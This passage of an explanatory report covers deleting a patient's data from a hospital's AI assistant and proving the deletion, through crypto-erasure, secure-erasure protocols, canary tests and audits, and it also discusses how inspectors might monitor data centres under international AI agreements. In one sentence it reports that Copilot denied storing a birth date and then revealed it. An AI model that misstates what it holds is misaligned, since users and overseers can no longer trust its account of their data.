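2. Find every copy of her data and everything the system derived from it, starting from the inventory of stores.
3. Delete each item, or destroy the key that decrypts it.
4. Record what staff did without recording what they deleted.
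5. Wait until the provider's own deletion period has ended, then test whether any of the data comes back.

Items derived from stored data cause the most trouble. Lin and colleagues explain that a single memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores, audit records and the general lessons an agent has drawn from experience. They cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues on an agent that learned new skills from old ones, some of them harmful. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing everything the agent had learned from them recovered more, but not all.

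An agent that is running during the deletion may also hold the data in its current plan, so staff should restart it. The assistant may also fetch the letter again from the patient's record, which the hospital has to keep. To prevent that, the hospital has to change what the assistant is allowed to read.

| Where the data may be | How to remove it | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder store | Delete the entry | Earlier versions in the database's history |
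| Assistant's notes | Delete them, and rewrite any that cover other patients too | Lessons drawn from several notes |
| Vector store | Delete the passage and its vector | Entries that the database has only marked as deleted |
| Prompt cache | Wait for it to expire | Copies on disk |
| 30-day log in the hospital's cloud account | Destroy the patient's key | A second, readable copy |
| Backups | Destroy the key, or delete the data again after any restore | Backups from before encryption |
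| Outside tools | Ask the operator | Whatever the operator keeps |
| Adapter trained on the letters | Delete or retrain it | Other copies of the adapter |

Like the log of who read which records, the deletion record should use a random number in place of the patient's name, and the hospital can give her that number. The record should also list the date, the stores searched, the method used in each and the test results.

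### When destroying a key is enough

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sanitisation as a process that makes access to data on a storage medium infeasible "for a given level of effort". The second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition. The three levels of sanitisation are clearing, which overwrites the data that ordinary commands can reach; purging, which also prevents a well-equipped laboratory from recovering the data; and destroying, which leaves the medium unusable.

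Overwriting a file works poorly on solid-state disks, because the disk usually writes the new data somewhere else and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. The hospital also can't shred a disk in a cloud company's data centre, because other customers use the same disk. NIST (2025) added "logical" sanitisation to its draft of the new guidance to account for cloud storage. Crypto-erasure is usually the practical choice for a cloud customer.

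Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, including copies nobody can find. If a hospital encrypts each patient's letters with a separate 256-bit key, it can make one patient's letters unreadable on every disk and in every backup by destroying those 32 bytes. Keys for 20,000 patients take up only 640 KB, so the hospital can keep them in one well-guarded place.

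Destroying a key is enough if all of these are true:

- The software encrypted the data before it first reached the disk. If someone turned encryption on later, the older, readable version may still be there.
- The key was random and the cipher is strong.
- Staff can find and destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, recovery services and the memory of running servers.
- Nobody has stored the data, or notes made from it, in readable form or under another key.

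A hospital that uses one key for all its patients can't crypto-erase one patient's letters without losing everyone's. Restoring last month's backup of the key store also restores any keys that staff have destroyed since then. Cloud key services can also delay deletion. Amazon's waits at least seven days before deleting a key, in case the customer made a mistake.

The revised guidance also covers how to sanitise keys and how far to trust a vendor's implementation. A self-encrypting disk's erase command will report success even if the disk generates predictable keys or keeps a spare copy of them in a hidden area. The hospital can inspect its own key store, but it has to trust the disk's manufacturer to have handled the disk's keys properly.

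### Why a message can't prove deletion

Suppose two providers each hold one copy of a hospital's letter. One deletes it and sends the hospital a signed certificate. The other first copies the letter to a disk in a drawer, then does the same. The dishonest provider can compute every message that the honest one can, so the hospital receives the same messages from both and cannot tell from them which provider kept a copy.

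The argument applies equally to hashes, answers to random challenges and videos of the deletion. Remote attestation can give evidence that a server ran a particular deletion program, if the hospital trusts the chip. But that program can delete only the copies it can find.

The dishonest provider could keep a copy because it had spare storage and digital data can be copied perfectly. Proofs of secure erasure leave the device no spare storage, and quantum certified deletion uses data that can't be copied.

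### Filling a memory with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a way to check that a cheap wireless sensor has erased its memory. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has memory, and the device stores them and then sends them all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit had no room for anything else.

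A device that secretly keeps one bit has no room for one bit of the verifier's random data, but it can guess that bit and pass the test half the time. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times with new random data, the device's chance of passing every time falls to about one in a million. This is true no matter how much computing power the device has.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a version in which the device returns only a short code computed from all the data. The code is a keyed checksum whose key is the last bits of the random data, so the device must receive and store everything before it can start the calculation. With an ordinary hash, the device could compute the code as the data arrived and store almost nothing. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

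Consider the same test on an accelerator with 80 GB of memory:

1. The verifier sends 80 GB of random data. At 1.25 GB a second, the speed of a 10-gigabit network link, this takes 64 seconds.
2. The accelerator overwrites its whole memory with the data, including the model's weights.
3. It computes the checksum, which takes eight seconds at 10 GB a second, and returns it.
4. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy and compares the two.

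If the accelerator still held the 3.3 GB cache of one hospital request, it would have no room for 3.3 GB of the random data and would have almost no chance of returning the right checksum. The verifier can't save time by sending a short seed and having the accelerator generate the data, because the accelerator could then generate each part as needed instead of storing it.

The test works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device has a small program in read-only memory to run the test. Any memory the verifier leaves out can hide data. NVIDIA's H100, for example, also has a 50 MB cache on the chip, enough for the text of 1,250 hospital requests. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the test program's own working memory in the checksum, so the verifier has to predict that memory's contents.

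The device must also have no outside help, but an accelerator in a data centre has many sources of it. For example, it could send the 3.3 GB cache to the server's main memory in a fraction of a second, pass the test and then fetch the cache back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as the device's entire writable memory matching the verifier's data at a single moment, so a device can meet that definition and still recover the letter a second later.

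One option is to disconnect the whole server and fill all its memory and disks with new data. A server with eight 80 GB accelerators, 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of disks would need about 32.6 TB, which takes over seven hours to send at 1.25 GB a second. That might be practical when a provider retires a server, but not between one patient's request and the next.

Later protocols relax the rule about outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves three protocols secure if the device's link to its accomplice is relatively slow. This condition suits a sensor that has to contact a distant computer by radio better than an accelerator with a fast connection to its neighbour. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares protocols of this kind and reports that one reduces the computation but erases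 only a small fraction of the memory.

Spot checks also save time but make the test less reliable. Perito and Tsudik suggest computing the checksum over 512 randomly chosen blocks of 128 bytes. They report a 99.94% chance of catching a device that has failed to store 1% of the data, although their formula gives 99.4%. On an 80 GB accelerator, checking 512 such blocks would catch a hidden 40 KB letter about once in 4,000 attempts.

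### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

In *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020), Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam describe an encrypted message whose holder can prove that they have destroyed it. The sender puts part of the information needed for decryption into qubits, such as single particles of light, and prepares each qubit in one of two settings. Nobody can copy a qubit whose state they don't know, and anyone who measures it in the wrong setting gets a random result and destroys the information it held.

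Qubits in one setting carry the information needed to read the message, and the rest are checks. To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit in the check setting, which destroys the information in the message qubits, and sends back the results. The sender knows which qubits were checks and compares the results for those. A holder who had measured everything in the other setting would have to guess each check, with a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting 100 of them right. Once the results pass, the holder can't read the message even if they later obtain the decryption key.

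The guarantee applies only while the message stays sealed. Once a model decrypts a letter to summarise it, the text is ordinary data that anyone can copy. The method might one day suit a sealed backup, but protecting the full text of one 40 KB request takes more than 320,000 qubits, all of which must stay undisturbed for as long as the backup exists.

### Memory wipes in agreements between states

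Governments might also want to erase accelerators to disrupt secret training. If two states agreed not to train models above a certain size, one of them could still do so secretly. Training must carry the model's weights from each step to the next, so inspectors could destroy a secret job's progress by making the accelerators fill their memory with random data between declared jobs, unless the operator had moved that progress elsewhere first.

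A wipe would therefore need to be combined with monitoring of the data centre's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The design also removes signals hidden in message timing and network headers. This could make it much harder to send a secret model out of the building before a wipe, but it wouldn't prevent the operator from moving the model to a disk inside the building.

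*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification, which use features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Memory wipes aren't among them, and several of the layers depend on keeping records of what the machines did. Chips could log traces of their activity, and taps could log a random sample of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors could also rerun random segments of training or everyday use to see whether they get the declared result, but only if somebody has kept the inputs.

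Cankaya and colleagues propose keeping a hash of all of a cluster's traffic and letting an auditor demand the original data later. If the hospital's provider ran a cluster monitored this way, the traffic would include the hospital's requests. A provider that had deleted them as promised couldn't produce them for the auditor, and might appear to be hiding a violation.

Both proposals aim to keep the data confidential while inspectors analyse it, but the provider has to store it until then. An agreement could reduce this conflict between deletion and inspection by setting a deadline for challenges. The provider could encrypt each day's traffic with a separate key and destroy the key when the deadline passed. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not apply to a hospital that ran a model on its own server.

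### FORGETMENOT's test of five commercial assistants

Most people delete data from an AI system by pressing a button in its settings. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how well those buttons work in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, using free accounts in June and July 2026.

They invented two people with 83 personal facts each, from a home address to a history of self-harm, and chose rare values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory. Some accounts learned the facts in ordinary conversations. Others received pasted text, such as an email, that contained the facts along with words like "remember". The researchers then questioned the assistants under three settings:

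- with chat history and saved memory both intact;
- with the chat history deleted but saved memory kept;
- with both deleted, after a wait of 48 hours to allow for delays that providers acknowledge.

They asked about each fact directly and also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that needed the fact or an urgent demand to complete a sentence. They used a language model to classify whether each answer revealed the true value, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 500. The table gives the percentage of answers to direct questions that revealed the fact. Replika's figures before deletion are estimates from the average for all five assistants.

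| Assistant | Ordinary chats: saved memory kept | Ordinary chats: all deleted | Pasted text: saved memory kept | Pasted text: all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
| Replika | About 26 | 13.4 | About 21 | 17.8 |

Every assistant disclosed some information after deletion. Even Gemini, which disclosed none in answer to direct questions after ordinary chats, did so in 2.9% of answers to indirect prompts. ChatGPT disclosed a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a visa approval and an estrangement from parents. Replika disclosed mental-health details in about 69% of its answers on that subject after ordinary chats, and in all of them after pasted text.

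These results are good evidence that the controls can fail, but the exact rates are less reliable. Jarin and colleagues don't report testing an account that had never received the facts, so it is unclear how often an assistant would have guessed an answer such as a relationship status. An assistant is unlikely to have guessed ulcerative colitis, but guessing could plausibly account for part of the total.

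Copilot's figures are also hard to explain, because deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything when text had been pasted in. Deletion may have failed on some accounts, and with only two invented people, one failure could change the average a great deal. Gemini's option to delete saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers followed the instructions for deleting chats instead.

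The 48-hour wait is also shorter than the 30 days OpenAI normally allows itself to remove deleted chats. Asking again after 30 days would have shown whether the facts were deleted late or not at all. Either way, an assistant shouldn't be able to use a chat that its user deleted two days ago.

The pages on which users can view their saved memories did not reliably show what had been retained. After ordinary chats, Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none of the 83 facts, but direct questions recovered about a third of them. A user who finds the page empty may conclude that there is nothing to delete.

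### What verified forgetting means

A claim that a system has forgotten something is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify who might look for the data or how. Lin and colleagues define verified forgetting as a bound on how often the deleted content can still be exposed. The tester first declares which stores the claim covers, which channels a person could use to reach them, and which questions or other probes to try. For every deleted item X, the condition is that

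Pr(a probe chosen at random exposes X) ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit between 0 and 1 that the tester sets before starting. The probes for each item can be sequences of questions as well as single ones. The claim covers only what the tester declared, so an assistant could meet the condition for questions typed into its chat window while a readable backup sat on a disk.

The tester must also show that the assistant could reveal the data before the deletion, or still reveals similar data that nobody deleted. Lin and colleagues suggest rerunning the same probes after someone restores an old copy of the memory. They also require the system to keep doing useful work that depends on memory, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would pass.

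### A canary test for the hospital

To run such a test, the hospital can invent 300 patients and put a different canary in each one's letter, such as an allergy to a drug with a made-up name. The assistant processes the letters, staff delete each patient's data by the normal procedure, and a tester later asks the assistant about each patient's allergy.

Suppose no canary reappears. If each had a chance p of reappearing, the probability of 300 silences would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is

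0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. Silence would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more, and the tester can put the upper limit at about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If the hospital deleted 2,000 letters a day, up to 20 of them could still be recoverable without contradicting the test.

The trials must be independent. Asking about one canary 300 times mostly tests a single deletion, and would probably miss a fault that affected one patient in 50. The hospital should spread the deletions over different days, staff and types of letter. If it deleted all 300 canaries in one batch just after an engineer had repaired the deletion program, the result would be weak evidence of how well deletion works in an ordinary week.

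The limit also applies only to the channel tested, in this case questions to the assistant. It doesn't cover what an administrator could find in the logs or what a thief could read from a backup.

### Controls, and what silence can hide

The assistant might have stayed silent about the canaries even if nobody had deleted them. To find out, the hospital should plant another 100 and leave them in place. If 60 of these reappear, a surviving canary has about a 60% chance of showing up. The limit on failed deletions is then roughly

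1% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7%.

If only 10 controls reappear, the limit rises to about 10%. FORGETMENOT found similarly low recall when Gemini and Claude were asked direct questions after ordinary chats, before the saved memories were deleted. If no controls reappear, the 300 negative results are not evidence of deletion.

The test could include another group of invented patients, whose canaries the assistant never received, to measure how often it guesses correctly. It should almost never guess a random made-up drug name, so this group matters more when the test uses realistic facts with few possible answers, such as whether a patient smokes.

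Even with good controls, an assistant's failure to repeat deleted information doesn't show that the information is gone from the store. The provider might have added a filter that blocks the deleted words from answers but leaves the letter in storage. The assistant might also have access to the fact but refuse to reveal it, or fail to retrieve it for that particular question. In one of Jarin and colleagues' tests, Copilot denied having a birth date stored when they asked directly, then gave the date in response to an indirect prompt.

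Lin and colleagues describe MemCut, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that separates these possibilities. It tests whether the system's ordinary search finds the deleted content, and then whether a model can recover it when the tester supplies the surviving items directly. The hospital can do the same with its own stores by searching the databases and logs for the canaries' names. It should also restore a backup on an isolated machine and search that. It can't search the provider's stores without the provider's help.

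### Ranking the outside evidence

The hospital has to rely on other evidence for stores it can't search. The table ranks four kinds from weakest to strongest by how directly they bear on what the provider has kept.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the provider promised, and what it owes if it breaks the promise | Whether it deleted anything |
| SOC 2 report | Whether an auditor found the provider's controls in place | Anything outside the audit's scope, sample or dates |
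| On-site inspection | What inspectors found in the systems they opened | Copies in places they didn't open |
| Court discovery | What the company's records and staff reveal under threat of legal penalties | Records that nobody searched or that someone had already destroyed |

A contract is still useful because it can require the provider to allow the other checks. It should name the data stores and time limits, since a promise to delete "customer data" may not cover classifier scores or vectors.

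SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The hospital should ask for a Type 2 report and check whether the audit covered deletion. Auditors usually test a sample. If they checked 25 randomly chosen deletions and found no failures, the same calculation as for the canaries gives an upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate. Outside reviews of attested systems such as Google's and Meta's examine the design and code more closely, but few of the hospital's likely suppliers have published one.

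An on-site inspection is stronger because inspectors can examine the stores directly. It works best with canaries, which the hospital can plant months earlier and have deleted, giving the inspectors the list only on the day of the visit. The inspectors then search the provider's logs, databases and backups with an administrator's access. A provider that doesn't know the canary names can't remove them selectively, though it could still fail to mention a whole storage system.

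Court discovery can uncover records that a provider would never show a visitor, including internal messages about a decision to keep a copy. But it is expensive and usually begins only after something has gone wrong. It can also force a provider to keep data, as when a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that its users had deleted.

Employees may know about a copy that no outsider would think to look for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. For example, if one engineer acts alone to keep a private copy of the letters, there is no accomplice who could report it.
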